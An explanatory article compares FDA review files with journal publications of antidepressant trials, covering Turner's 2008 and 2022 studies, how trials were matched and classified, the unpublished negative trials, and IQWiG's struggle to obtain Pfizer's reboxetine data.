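# FDA review files compared with the published literature on antidepressant trials

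## Antidepressant trials and the records the FDA keeps on them

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. For an antidepressant, most of the evidence comes from clinical trials that the company plans and pays for. Doctors mostly learn about these trials from medical journals. FDA staff also assess the trials in the medical and statistical reviews they write of a company's application to market a drug. A company must report its trials to the FDA whether or not they succeed, but it has had much more freedom over what to publish in journals. Researchers can therefore compare the FDA reviews with the journal articles to measure what was left out or changed.

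Erick Turner, a psychiatrist and former FDA reviewer, led the best-known comparison of FDA files with published antidepressant trials. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) checked whether and how journals had reported 74 trials in the FDA's files, which covered 12 antidepressants and 12,564 patients. Of the published trials, 94% appeared positive, while the FDA had judged only 51% of all 74 trials positive. The meaning of both figures depends on how companies run trials and what the FDA counts as success.

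### One trial, from protocol to result

The FDA approved the antidepressant vilazodone in January 2011. One of the drug's trials, GNSC-04-DP-02, had 409 patients, with 205 in the group taking 40 mg of vilazodone and 204 in the group taking a placebo, a dummy pill with no active ingredient. These figures come from *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), which repeated the comparison of FDA review files with published papers for newer drugs.

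Patients were assigned to groups at random. This is called randomisation, and it means the groups differed at the outset only by chance. The trial included a placebo group because depressed people often improve without any drug. Episodes often end by themselves, and the attention and hope that come with treatment also help, so only the difference between the groups counts as the drug's effect. The trial was also double-blind, so neither the patients nor the clinicians who rated them knew who was taking the drug and who the placebo. Blinding is important in this field because no blood test measures depression, and the result depends on somebody's judgement.

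That judgement is usually a score on a rating scale. The best known is probably the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale. On this scale, a clinician interviews the patient, scores 17 items such as low mood, guilt and insomnia, and adds them up to a total between 0 and 52, where higher is worse. Investigators then compare the groups' average fall in score, typically over six to eight weeks.

Even this simple design lets investigators measure the result in several ways. They could look at week six or week eight, at the average score or the share of patients whose score halved, and at everyone who started or only those who stayed to the end. With enough comparisons, one or two will favour the drug by chance. So before the trial begins, the company names one measurement in the protocol, the written plan for the trial. This is the primary outcome, and it determines whether the trial succeeds. All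 other outcomes are secondary.

Trials usually test the primary outcome with a P value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug were no better than placebo. By convention, a result is statistically significant when P is below 0.05. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance for drug companies, also gives the equivalent threshold of 0.025 for a one-sided test, which counts only chance differences in the drug's favour.

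A P value depends on both the size of the difference between drug and placebo and the number of patients in the trial. An effect size measures only the size of the difference. It is the difference between the drug and placebo averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely patients' scores vary. Suppose scores fall by an average of 10 points with the drug and 8 with placebo, and the standard deviation is 8 points. The effect size is then 2 divided by 8, or 0.25. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

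This invented result would have a P value of about 0.13 with 148 patients split evenly, and about 0.01 with 440. Those are roughly the median sizes Turner and colleagues found for trials of the older and the newer antidepressants, so the same modest benefit would miss significance in a typical trial of an older drug and reach it in a typical trial of a newer one. A non-significant trial is therefore weak evidence that a drug does nothing. In *Understanding Antidepressant Research*, an interview about the first comparison, Turner (2009) said that the drug did numerically better than placebo in almost every trial, though often not by enough to be significant.

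### What the company files, and what the FDA does with it

According to *A Taxpayer-Funded Clinical Trials Registry and Results Database* (Turner, 2004), a company that intends to use a US trial to support a marketing application must file the protocol with the FDA before the trial begins, as part of an investigational new drug application. The company files the protocols of later trials in the same programme as amendments. Each protocol must set out exactly how the company will collect and analyse the data. A trial that has gone through this process is an FDA-registered trial, which is not the same as a trial listed in a public registry.

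The company submits the results later, in its new drug application, once the trial programme is complete. It must report what it found using the methods it named in advance, and it must include the raw data. Because the FDA already has a list of the trials and a plan for each, its reviewers can notice if the company leaves out a trial that went badly or promotes a secondary outcome to primary.

A physician, a statistician and a pharmacologist, among others, then write reviews. The medical review, or clinical review, covers each important trial's design, patients, benefits and side effects. Its discussion of efficacy alone usually runs to tens of pages, while the drug's package insert has a few paragraphs on the trials. For the statistical review, the statistician examines the company's analysis and often reruns it from the raw data, following the method in the original protocol. Senior staff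 add shorter reviews before the agency decides.

Turner's example of what readers can learn from these documents comes from trials of controlled-release paroxetine, an antidepressant, in panic disorder. A journal review article had said the drug was effective in three well-designed studies. The FDA's statistician also counted three studies but found only one of them strongly positive. In the second, the primary analysis gave a P value of 0.38, far from significant, while a secondary analysis limited to the observed cases gave 0.039. The third was negative in both analyses, with P values of 0.33 and 0.57. A journal reader who saw only the 0.039 could not have known that it was not from the primary analysis.

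In 2008, Turner and colleagues argued for using the FDA's primary outcome because it was set before the results came in, which keeps down the rate of false positives whatever the merits of the scale. They didn't claim that it is always the best measure of whether a drug helps, and that doesn't follow from their argument.

### The verdicts

FDA reviewers judge each trial by whether it supports approval. A trial is positive if the drug clearly beat placebo on the primary outcome, and negative if it clearly did not. The 2008 study labeled trials that fit neither description "questionable". In these trials, the drug typically did not do significantly better than placebo on the primary outcome but did on several secondary ones. When a trial compared several doses with placebo and only some succeeded, the researchers used the FDA's overall decision on the trial.

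The questionable group also includes failed trials, which here means trials that cannot show whether the new drug works. Many antidepressant trials have a third group of patients who take an established drug. In one of the vilazodone trials, 115 patients received citalopram, which the FDA had approved in 1998. If neither drug beats placebo, the trial is considered failed because something is probably wrong with it. The placebo group may have improved so much that no drug could have shown an advantage. If the established drug beats placebo and the new one doesn't, the result counts against the new drug.

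Under this scheme, 38 of the 74 trials of older antidepressants were positive, 24 were negative and 12 were questionable. Separating negative trials from questionable ones takes some judgement, and a company could fairly object to having a failed trial counted against its drug. The 51% figure counts only the positive trials, so it does not depend on how the others are divided.

### Approval with negative trials on file

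The FDA can approve a drug even if some of its trials were negative. US law requires a company to provide "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, meaning adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what the company claims. According to STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*, this requirement dates from 1962, and the FDA interpreted it to mean two such trials. In practice, this has set a minimum number of positive trials but no maximum number of negative ones. Vilazodone, for example, was approved with two positive trials and five negative ones.

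There can be good reasons for discounting a negative trial. Both positive vilazodone trials tested 40 mg a day, and three of the five negative trials tested nothing above 20 mg. But dose can't explain all the negative results, since one of the other negative trials included a group on 40 to 60 mg. The strongest warning in the FDA draft is about a negative trial precise enough to rule out any meaningful benefit. Such a trial could cast doubt on positive trials of the same drug unless there is a compelling explanation for the difference. A small trial that misses significance does not rule out a meaningful benefit.

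Requiring two positive trials mainly guards against chance results. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, point out that a drug with no effect would produce a significant favourable result in 250 of 10,000 single trials, but in both trials of only about 6 in 10,000 pairs. The second figure assumes that the company runs exactly two trials. If it runs seven, as with vilazodone, the chance that an ineffective drug gets at least two favourable results rises to about 120 in 10,000. This is not evidence that vilazodone is ineffective, but it shows that judging two successes requires knowing how many trials were run, which the FDA's reviewers know and journal readers may not.

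The FDA's expectation of two trials is now changing. The law has allowed approval on one trial plus confirmatory evidence since 1997, and this had already become common in some fields, especially oncology. In February 2026, Prasad, then head of the FDA's biologics centre, and Makary, then the agency's commissioner, announced that one trial with confirmatory evidence would be the default. They argued that knowledge of a drug's mechanism can now provide much of the confidence that a second trial used to give. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former senior officials had raised concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy. The draft guidance followed in June. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) that the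 draft does not change the statute and that comments are due by 22 September 2026. In late August, the FDA still listed the document as a non-binding draft.

It is hard to say how the new default would apply to an antidepressant. Prasad and Makary write that the FDA may still ask for more trials where a drug's mechanism is nonspecific, or where the outcome is short-term or liable to fluctuate, as a depression score over a few weeks seems to be. But the draft would let successful trials of other approved drugs in the same class serve as confirmatory evidence, which would help a company adding another drug to an existing class. The antidepressants in both of Turner's comparisons predate the change, since the FDA approved them between 1987 and 2013.

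### How outsiders get the files

The FDA did not write its reviews for publication. For the eight older drugs in the 2008 study, Turner's group used paper copies that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The reviews of the four newer drugs were already on the agency's website, in a database called Drugs@FDA. This difference is largely due to a 1996 amendment on electronic records. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials*, a similar comparison for schizophrenia drugs, used reviews from the website for seven of its eight drugs. It needed a request only for risperidone, which the FDA had approved in 1993, before the amendment applied.

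The package for an approved drug typically includes the medical and statistical reviews, the summaries by senior staff and the label, but the FDA blacks out what it regards as trade secrets or confidential business information. In 2004 Turner found the coverage of Drugs@FDA sporadic. Reviews were missing for several approved uses of psychiatric drugs, for no obvious reason, and the available files were not searchable. Reviews of applications that the FDA had turned down were generally unavailable.

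Some trials never enter the FDA's files. The agency does not review most trials funded by other government agencies or foundations, nor many of those that academic investigators run with a company's money. The files may also lack studies that a company runs after approval to show that its drug beats a competitor's. They come close to a full list of the trials a company ran to get an antidepressant approved, but not of all trials of that drug.

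Within those limits, researchers can use the files to distinguish two ways a published record can mislead. Turner and colleagues define study publication bias as occurring when a study's results determine whether it is published at all. In outcome reporting bias, the study is published, but which outcomes are reported or emphasized depends on their results. The second paroxetine trial could have been an example of either. If the company had kept it out of the journals because of the 0.38, that would have been study publication bias. An article that led with the 0.039 and left out the 0.38 would have been outcome reporting bias, which would have been harder to catch because a reader looking for the trial would have found it.

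## How trials in the FDA files were matched with journal articles

To find out which kind of bias affected a trial, researchers have to find the journal article about it, or conclude that none exists, and then decide what a reader would take the article's main result to be. The 94% and 51% figures in the 2008 study both depend on the rules for these steps. Arifula Khan and Irving Kirsch had already used FDA files to estimate how well antidepressants work, and Melander's group in Sweden had compared a regulator's files with publications. Turner and colleagues matched FDA files with journal articles trial by trial for 12 drugs, which let them measure how much selective publication had raised the drugs' apparent effect.

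### Listing the trials

The FDA approved the 12 drugs between 1987 and 2004. According to Turner, six were selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors, the group that includes fluoxetine (Prozac), and none were tricyclics or other antidepressants from before 1987. The 12 drugs contain only ten active ingredients, because controlled-release paroxetine and extended-release venlafaxine had their own trials and are counted separately from the original versions.

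The 74 trials are all the randomised, double-blind, placebo-controlled trials of short-term treatment for depression in adults from each drug's phase 2 and phase 3 programme. Companies use these phases to test whether a drug works.

For each trial, the researchers recorded the FDA's verdict and the figures needed to calculate an effect size. They used double extraction, in which two people separately copy the data from the reviews and then compare their copies. For the 2022 update, Turner and colleagues had three teams do this, used spreadsheet formulas to flag discrepancies, and then resolved them. Double extraction catches copying errors, but not mistakes in the FDA review itself or passages that both people misread in the same way.

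### Searching for the articles

The researchers searched for each trial in PubMed (the main free index of medical articles), the reference lists of review articles and the Cochrane Central Register of Controlled Trials. If they found no article, they telephoned or e-mailed the sponsoring company's medical-information department. If that also failed, they sent the department a certified letter to ask whether the company had published the results, with a deadline for a written reply. They counted a trial as unpublished only if none of these steps led to an article.

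The letter matters because the company knows best where its trial appeared and has the strongest reason to object if outsiders call it unpublished. Landers (2008), in *Study focuses on publication bias in journals*, quoted the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* as saying they published the paper because its authors "went to such extremes to find all the previously unpublished data".

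Most of these trials predate the rules on public registration, so the researchers could not count on a shared number to link an article to an FDA file. Instead, they matched trials by the drug, the dose groups, the number of patients, any established drug used for comparison, the length of the trial and the name of the principal investigator. One or two of these details would not always be enough. For example, both positive trials among the newer vilazodone studies compared 40 mg with placebo and had no third group, but one had 205 and 204 patients in its groups and the other had 235 and 233.

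The researchers looked for articles about a single trial and excluded those covering several. If a trial had more than one article of its own, they used the earliest. The 2022 update makes the reason for preferring stand-alone articles clearer, describing the search as one for publications that clinicians could reasonably discover. The study was meant to establish what a doctor would have concluded from the journals, which isn't always the same as what a company had disclosed somewhere.

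### What counts as an article's main result

Few of the articles stated which outcome was primary, so the researchers inferred it using a rule that leaves little room for interpretation. The apparent primary outcome was the drug-placebo comparison that came first in the text of the results section, or in the first table or figure cited in that text.

The second paroxetine trial in panic disorder was not among the 74, but it illustrates the rule. If an article had reported the secondary P value of 0.039 first, it would have conflicted with the FDA's verdict, even if it gave the primary P value of 0.38 later. Reporting the 0.38 first would have made the article agree with the verdict, whatever else its authors stressed.

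The researchers put each trial into one of three categories by comparing the FDA's judgment with the apparent primary outcome.

| Category | Trials | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Published, agrees with the FDA's verdict | 40 (54%) | 7,272 (58%) |
| Published as positive, conflicts with the FDA's verdict | 11 (15%) | 1,843 (15%) |
| Not published | 23 (31%) | 3,449 (27%) |

The percentages at the start of the study come from these counts but have different denominators. Journals had published 51 of the trials. Of these, 37 were positive according to both the FDA and the article, and 11 were positive only according to the article, for a total of 48 of 51, or 94%. The FDA judged 38 trials positive, which is 51% of all 74, a total that readers of the journals had no way of knowing.

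### Turning P values into effect sizes

The researchers also wanted an effect size for each trial from both the FDA reviews and the journal articles, because counting positive and negative trials doesn't distinguish a trial that narrowly missed significance from one that showed no benefit. An effect size is usually calculated from the average score in each group and the pooled standard deviation, which combines the spread of scores in the two groups. Neither the FDA reviews nor the articles reported these figures consistently, so the researchers used the P value and the number of patients, which together are enough to calculate the effect size.

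The link is the t statistic, from which a standard test of two averages gets its P value. It is the difference between the averages divided by the standard error of that difference, and the standard error is the pooled standard deviation multiplied by √(1/n_drug + 1/n_placebo), where n is the number of patients in each group. If one multiplies t by that same square root, the root cancels and leaves the difference divided by the standard deviation. This is the effect size known as Hedges's g:

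g = t × √(1/n_drug + 1/n_placebo)

The researchers used a spreadsheet function to calculate t from the P value and the total number of patients. They made t negative if the drug had done worse than placebo. They then applied a small correction to g, because it comes out slightly too high in small samples.

In a trial with 75 patients in each group, close to the median for the older antidepressants, a P value of exactly 0.05 corresponds to a t of about 1.98. Multiplying that by the square root of 1/75 + 1/75, or 0.163, gives about 0.32, the smallest observed effect that would count as positive in a trial of that size. For the vilazodone trial with 205 and 204 patients, the threshold was only about 0.19.

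That threshold is high for these drugs. The average effect in the FDA data was 0.31. If every drug truly had this effect, slightly fewer than half of trials with 75 patients per group would succeed. A company testing an effective drug in trials of the usual size should therefore have expected many negative results.

The formula is exact for a plain comparison of two averages, but approximate if the P value comes from an analysis that adjusts for something else, such as how depressed the patients were at the start. Vague reporting is a bigger problem. Some sources gave only "P<0.05" or "not significant", so the researchers had to follow a set procedure to replace these with a number, which makes the resulting effect size partly an assumption. With 75 patients per group, "P<0.05" in the drug's favour fits any g above 0.32, and "not significant" fits any g from about −0.32 to 0.32.

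If a trial tested several doses, the researchers averaged the doses' effect sizes into one, giving larger groups more weight. They then combined the trials of each drug, and of all 12 drugs together, in a random-effects meta-analysis, which gives more precise trials more weight and allows the true effect to vary between trials.

Matching the trials made several comparisons possible. Comparing the journal figure with the FDA figure for the same published trials isolates outcome reporting bias, because only the reporting differs. Comparing published with unpublished trials, using FDA figures for both, isolates study publication bias. Comparing the journal figure with the FDA figure for all 74 trials measures the two biases together, and this comparison produced the study's headline estimate of how much the published effect was inflated.

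### Why the list has to be complete

Researchers cannot tell from journals alone which trials went unpublished. To measure what is missing, they need a complete cohort, which is a list of all the studies started, made before anyone knew the results. The FDA's files come close to being such a list for the trials in a marketing application, because companies file their protocols with the agency in advance.

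The files also contain the analysis plan and the results. *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, a critical essay on the evidence for these drugs, points out that the FDA's review process also leaves less room for manipulating the analyses. From a list of trials alone, Turner's group could have counted only the missing ones. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, which extended the cohort to 105 trials, describes ten negative trials that journal articles had turned into positive ones. It notes that without the FDA reviews, nobody could have concluded that these trials had failed when analysed according to protocol.

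Before 2008, researchers had used several other sources to look for selective publication. Some surveyed authors about trials they had left unpublished. These surveys depend on who answers, and investigators who left unwelcome results unpublished have little reason to respond. Others started from the records of ethics committees, which approve studies before they begin, so the results can't affect which studies are listed. But committees approve plans, so researchers generally have to ask the investigators for the results. Each committee also sees only a local share of any drug's trials.

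When a public body pays for research, its funding records can also be used to identify trials. *Does Publication Bias Inflate the Apparent Efficacy of Psychological Treatment* took its list of psychotherapy trials for depression from US National Institutes of Health grants, and found that 13 of 55 funded trials had not led to a publication. No such list exists for trials that companies pay for themselves. Researchers can ask the companies for data, as Cipriani's group did for a comparison of antidepressants that appeared shortly before Turner's 2009 interview. Turner objected that nobody could verify that the companies had handed over everything, or that what they handed over wasn't spun.

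Statistical tests are attractive because they don't need a full list of trials. The best known is the funnel plot, a graph of each trial's effect size against its precision. Results from small trials scatter more widely around the average than results from large ones, so a full set of trials should look like a symmetrical funnel. If small trials with poor results are missing, one corner of the funnel is empty.

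Trinquart, Chatellier and Ravaud (2012), in *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, drew a funnel plot of the published trials from Turner's study for each of the 12 drugs. They saw no asymmetry in any of the plots, although 23 of the 74 trials were missing. Each plot had few points, with an average of about four published trials per drug. The unpublished trials were also nearly as large as the published ones, with a median of 146 patients against 153, so there was no reason to expect a gap among the smaller trials. Moreno, Sutton and colleagues (2009), in *Novel methods to deal with publication biases*, did find severe asymmetry in the journal data. However, asymmetry can have other causes, and it doesn't show which trials are missing.

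Trinquart and colleagues also tested two ways of correcting the published effect sizes by comparing the results with the FDA's figures. One method extrapolates from the published trials to a hypothetical, perfectly precise trial. It reduced the effect of fluoxetine from 0.27 to practically zero, although the FDA figure was 0.26. The other method gives extra weight to the kinds of trial least likely to be published. It did much better, coming within 0.02 of the FDA figures for venlafaxine and immediate-release paroxetine, but it left mirtazapine at 0.42 against the FDA's 0.35. A researcher with only the journal articles would have had two quite different corrections and no way to choose between them.

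A sceptical reader might still have noticed that the published results were suspiciously positive. Even with the journals' average effect of 0.41, only about 70% of trials with 75 patients per group should reach significance, but 94% of the published ones appeared to. The reader couldn't have known from this whether the missing results were in unpublished trials or had been left out of published ones.

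### Trials that shared an article

Eli Lilly, the maker of duloxetine, objected to excluding articles that each covered several trials. According to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Lilly lashes out at clinical data suppression suggestion* (2008), the company pointed out that two duloxetine trials on the study's unpublished list, HMAT-A and HMAQ-B, had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in 2002 and in another in 2003. The results had also been on Lilly's website since 2004. Lilly accepted that the rule might suit an academic discussion but thought it was the wrong standard for judging whether a company had been open about its data. A spokeswoman for Wyeth, the maker of venlafaxine, said in Landers's article that the company also released results through abstracts and presentations.

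Turner and colleagues had conceded part of this in their paper, writing that they had probably counted some technically published trials as unpublished. They added that earlier research had linked bundling positive and negative trials with publishing the same results more than once.

Ten years later, a group that included Turner checked how much the rule mattered (de Vries, Roest and colleagues, 2018, *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*). They took 105 trials of 16 antidepressants, the original 74 plus 31 newer ones, and searched for articles that pooled patients' data from two or more of them. Of the 32 trials without an article of their own, 23 were included in pooled articles. So Lilly was right that many of the trials counted as unpublished had appeared in print in some form.

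Only 13 of the 107 pooled articles set out to show whether the drug beat placebo, which was the question the trials had been designed to answer. Four of the 13 gave separate results for individual trials, covering five trials in all. Articles with some other main purpose included the results of three more. For the remaining 15 trials, a doctor could have found an article that used the patients' data and still not have learned how the trial came out. Lilly's two trials were in 44 and 36 pooled articles.

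If one counts every pooled article as publication, only nine of the 105 trials remain unpublished. The FDA judged none of the nine positive, although it judged just over half of the 105 positive. The chance of that would be about one in a thousand if results had no influence on publication, so the association remains even under the count most favourable to the companies, though it is much weaker. *Reporting Bias in Drug Trials Submitted to the Food and Drug Administration* (Rising, Bacchetti and Bero, 2008) used similar matching for new drugs of all kinds that the FDA approved in 2001 and 2002, and classed trials reported only in pooled articles as incompletely published, which is probably the fairer label.

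In the follow-up, de Vries and colleagues also found two slips in the 2008 study. Its search had missed a stand-alone article on a paroxetine trial, UK-06. Turner's group had also made an exception to its own rule by counting two identically designed trials of controlled-release paroxetine as published, although they shared one article. With both corrections, 50 of the 74 trials have an article of their own, compared with 51 in the 2008 study.

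### Judgement in the classification

Taking the first comparison in the results section as the main one can produce errors in both directions. An article might be wrongly counted as conflicting with the FDA because it begins with a secondary outcome for some harmless reason and states the primary result plainly a paragraph later. That can't account for many of the conflicts in 2008, because nine of the 11 articles left out the nonsignificant primary result altogether. Conversely, an article that reports the nonsignificant primary outcome first counts as agreeing with the FDA even if its abstract concludes that the drug works. In the larger cohort, *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* found five such abstracts among the articles on the 15 negative trials that had been reported as negative.

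Interpreting the FDA's verdict also takes some judgement. De Vries and colleagues counted 54 of the 105 trials as positive, and *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* counted 53. For the older drugs alone, the 2022 update lists 4 of 37 negative trials as transparently published, while the 2008 paper lists 3 of 36. These small differences suggest that a careful second reading would reclassify one or two trials without changing the overall pattern.

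Turner and colleagues checked whether their main association depended on such choices. Positive trials were about 12 times as likely as the others to appear in an article that agreed with the FDA (95% confidence interval, 6 to 22). The association remained significant when the researchers excluded the 12 questionable trials, whose verdicts were borderline. It also remained significant when they counted only whether a trial had been published, a test that doesn't use the main-result rule.

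The authors answered the possible objection that some trials were too flawed to publish by noting that the protocols followed international guidelines and that well-funded, well-staffed companies had carried out the trials. They thought a company that doesn't publish should give a convincing public reason, in fairness to the patients who had put themselves at risk. They did not claim to know why any particular trial went unpublished, and their method can't show this because it can't distinguish an article the company never wrote from one a journal turned down.

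### Limits of the FDA reviews as a standard

The 2008 study included only doses that the FDA later approved. This is reasonable for measuring how well a drug works as doctors prescribe it, but it tends to exclude failures, because the FDA chooses doses partly based on which ones succeeded. Those failures are the results companies are most tempted to leave out of journals.

For some of the newer drugs in the 2022 update, the label left it unclear whether a dose was approved, so Turner and colleagues calculated the results with and without the doubtful doses. When they included those doses, the average effect size was 0.05 higher in the journals than in the FDA data. When they kept only the clearly approved doses, the difference fell to about zero, mainly because the FDA-based figure rose. If the same pattern held for the older trials, the 2008 estimate of this difference is, if anything, too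 low.

The sample was also limited to approved drugs, because the researchers did not have the FDA's reviews of drugs it had turned down. The 51% is therefore not the success rate for trials of all potential antidepressants, some of which must have failed completely. The comparison also cannot show how journals treated trials of the rejected drugs.

The sample also lacks the trials that companies ran after approval to compare their drug with a competitor's. Turner said in 2009 that nothing stops a company from leaving such a trial unpublished if its own drug does worse. A doctor choosing between two antidepressants would want those trials, but there is no complete set of them to check the journals against.

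The reviews are also working documents and can have gaps. *Discrepancies between FDA documents and ClinicalTrials.gov for Orphan Drug-related clinical trial data* examined medical reviews of drugs for rare diseases. Some reviews had no table of clinical studies, so the researchers had to search the whole text for trials. In the review of the cancer drug Brukinsa, the table omitted one of the pivotal trials, which are meant to prove that the drug works. Turner studied different drugs, but anyone who relies on such a table alone could miss a trial discussed elsewhere in the same review.

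Turner and colleagues acknowledged that the FDA's primary outcome is not necessarily the best measure of whether a drug helps. However, it gives considerable protection against false positives. An ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of a significant result in its favour on any one outcome. If the company measures ten unrelated outcomes and picks the best afterwards, the chance rises to about 22%. Outcomes in a depression trial overlap a good deal, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 2.5%.

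The comparison can't detect a fault that both records share. Even when FDA statisticians rerun the analysis, the data come from the company's trial. If side effects let clinicians guess who was taking the drug, and this shifted their ratings, the effect sizes in the FDA review and the article would both be based on those ratings and would match. Turner gave an example of the same problem when he discussed why paroxetine had the largest effect size of the 12 drugs. He said it might be the most effective, or its trials might have dealt better with patients who improve on placebo.

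## Trials that never reached a journal

Turner and colleagues found no journal article for 23 of the trials. The FDA had judged only one of these positive, a small trial with 80 patients.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published, agrees with the FDA | Published as positive, conflicts with the FDA | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
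| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Of the 36 trials that were not positive, 22 (61%) went unpublished, compared with 3% of the positive trials. The unpublished trials came from more than one company, and ten of the 12 drugs had at least one. The exceptions were fluoxetine and controlled-release paroxetine. Vilazodone, one of the newer drugs, had five negative trials, none of which was published in a journal.

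Studies often go unpublished. *Reporting bias in medical research* (McGauran, Wieseler and colleagues, 2010) cites follow-ups of research plans from ethics committees in Europe, the United States and Australia, in which only about half of the plans had led to a publication. It also cites a study of more than 900 trials of 90 new drugs in FDA reviews, which found that journals had published 43% of the trials. Antidepressant companies published a larger share of their trials than that, but almost all the trials missing from journals were unsuccessful, and this pattern needs explaining.

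The unpublished trials were nearly as large as the published ones, and the slight difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.29). Size therefore doesn't seem to explain why they went unpublished, although small trials are less informative and may interest editors less. Delay probably doesn't explain it either. Positive results tend to reach print sooner, so an early search would miss slow negative ones, but the FDA had approved half of the 12 drugs by August 1996, more than a decade before Turner's paper appeared. The follow-up ten years later added only one stand-alone article, which the first search had missed.

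### Companies or journals

To find out whether trials go unpublished because companies don't submit them or because journals reject them, researchers have to follow studies from approval or manuscripts from submission. McGauran's review summarises both kinds of research.

One group followed up studies that US institutional review boards (ethics committees) had approved. Of the 124 that remained unpublished, journals had rejected only six, or about 5%. Another group tracked 745 manuscripts submitted to *JAMA* and found no statistically significant difference in publication rates between positive and negative studies. Analyses at other journals had similar results. In surveys, investigators most often said they had not submitted a paper because the results were negative or because they lacked interest, time or other resources.

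The equal acceptance rates at *JAMA* could hide a preference for positive results. If investigators submit only their best negative studies, editors should accept more of those than of the positive ones. Investigators may also hold a paper back because they expect a rejection, which would make journals partly responsible for papers they never received. None of this research followed the antidepressant trials themselves. It suggests that companies probably never submitted most of the 23, but doesn't prove this for any particular trial.

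Lack of time and money is a less convincing excuse for not publishing a trial when it comes from a drug company than from a hospital doctor, and a company has a commercial reason to hide a failed trial. McGauran and colleagues cite several reports of sponsors restricting publication or trying to prevent it, and New York's attorney general accused GlaxoSmithKline of concealing trials of paroxetine in children.

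### The defence that the trials were flawed

A company might defend withholding a trial because it was badly conducted. Turner's group answered that companies should then give a public reason for not publishing. That doesn't fully answer the defence, because poor conduct also makes a trial more likely to fail. Careless ratings add noise to the scores, and patients who are barely ill when they enrol have little room to improve. Flawed trials would then be more common among the negative ones, and a company that decided purely on quality would still publish fewer negative trials.

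Half of the questionable trials, which include the failed ones, went unpublished, compared with two-thirds of the clearly negative trials. If trials went unpublished because they were flawed, the questionable trials should have had the higher rate. The other six questionable trials were published as successes, so their sponsors evidently didn't think them too flawed to print. These numbers are small, though, and a better test would be to rate the published and unpublished trials of one drug by the same criteria, as German researchers did for the antidepressant reboxetine.

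### The struggle for the reboxetine data

Reboxetine (Edronax) acts on noradrenaline, not on serotonin as selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs) do. *Finding studies on reboxetine* (Wieseler, McGauran and Kaiser, 2010) reports that several European countries, including Britain and Germany, have approved the drug since 1997, but that the FDA declined to approve it in 2001. So it is not one of Turner's 12 drugs, and researchers who searched the FDA's website found no trials of it. Most of the results were in the manufacturer's files.

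Wieseler and her co-authors work for Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG). It assesses treatments for the Federal Joint Committee, the main decision-making body of the country's statutory health insurance system. The committee had commissioned an assessment of the antidepressants reboxetine, mirtazapine and bupropion.

Before IQWiG uses unpublished data, it asks the manufacturer to sign an agreement. The company must list every trial of the drug it has sponsored, published or not, then hand over documents on the trials IQWiG selects and let IQWiG publish the results. These documents are usually clinical study reports, the long, detailed reports on single trials that companies submit to regulators. IQWiG requires the full list so that the company can't choose which unpublished trials to supply, a concern Turner also had about company data.

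Pfizer, whose predecessor companies had run nearly all the reboxetine trials, did not provide the list. IQWiG did its own search and found at least 16 trials with about 4,600 patients, though it knew of some trials only from mentions in review articles. It had usable data on about 1,600 of the patients. In June 2009, IQWiG announced in *Pfizer conceals study data* (2009) that key information was missing for nine of the 16 trials. Its director, Peter Sawicki, said that "deception through concealment" was no trivial offence. Pfizer had given IQWiG no reason for refusing, but a spokesman told the newspaper *Die Welt* that the company had supplied sufficient data, according to In Vivo Blog's *Pfizer deceives while GSK shines* (2009).

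In its preliminary report, IQWiG declined to judge reboxetine because an analysis of the available trials would have been biased. After the publicity, Pfizer supplied ten trials that had been unpublished or only partly published. IQWiG then reviewed 17 trials for its final report and found no proof that reboxetine helped people with depression. It summarised the report in *Antidepressants* (2009) that November.

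Missing data doesn't always hide a bad result. Essex Pharma, the maker of mirtazapine, had also withheld study reports and released them at the same stage, but IQWiG's conclusion stayed the same. More patients responded to mirtazapine than to placebo. GlaxoSmithKline had from the start provided everything IQWiG requested on the third drug, bupropion.

### How the unpublished trials changed the result

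In *Reboxetine for acute treatment of major depression* (*BMJ*, 2010), Eyding, Lelgemann and colleagues analysed 13 short-term trials that compared reboxetine with placebo, an SSRI or both. Of the 4,098 patients, 3,033 (74%) had been in trials whose main results were unpublished. For the comparison with placebo, the share was 86%, and the published results covered only two trials and 310 patients.

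The researchers counted a patient as a responder if their score on the Hamilton scale fell by at least half, and as in remission if it ended at or below a fixed threshold, usually 10. The table adds up the patients in the published trials and in all the trials. The published figures for remission and response come from a single trial, 014. The response figures leave out the other published trial, 091, because its result differed so much from the rest.

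| Outcome | Published: reboxetine | Published: placebo | All trials: reboxetine | All trials: placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remission | 48% | 27% | 43% | 39% |
| Response | 56% | 34% | 51% | 46% |
| Stopped treatment because of side effects | 10% | 10% | 12% | 6% |

Eyding's group compared the treatments using odds ratios. The odds of remission are the number of patients in remission divided by the number who are not, and an odds ratio of 1 means that the odds are the same in both groups. For remission, the odds ratio was 2.51 in trial 014 but 1.17 across all the trials, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.91 to 1.51, so including all the trials removed most of the apparent benefit. The researchers concluded that the published data had overestimated reboxetine's benefit over placebo by 99% to 115%. The higher figure comes from the remission results, since 2.51 is about 115% higher than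 1.17.

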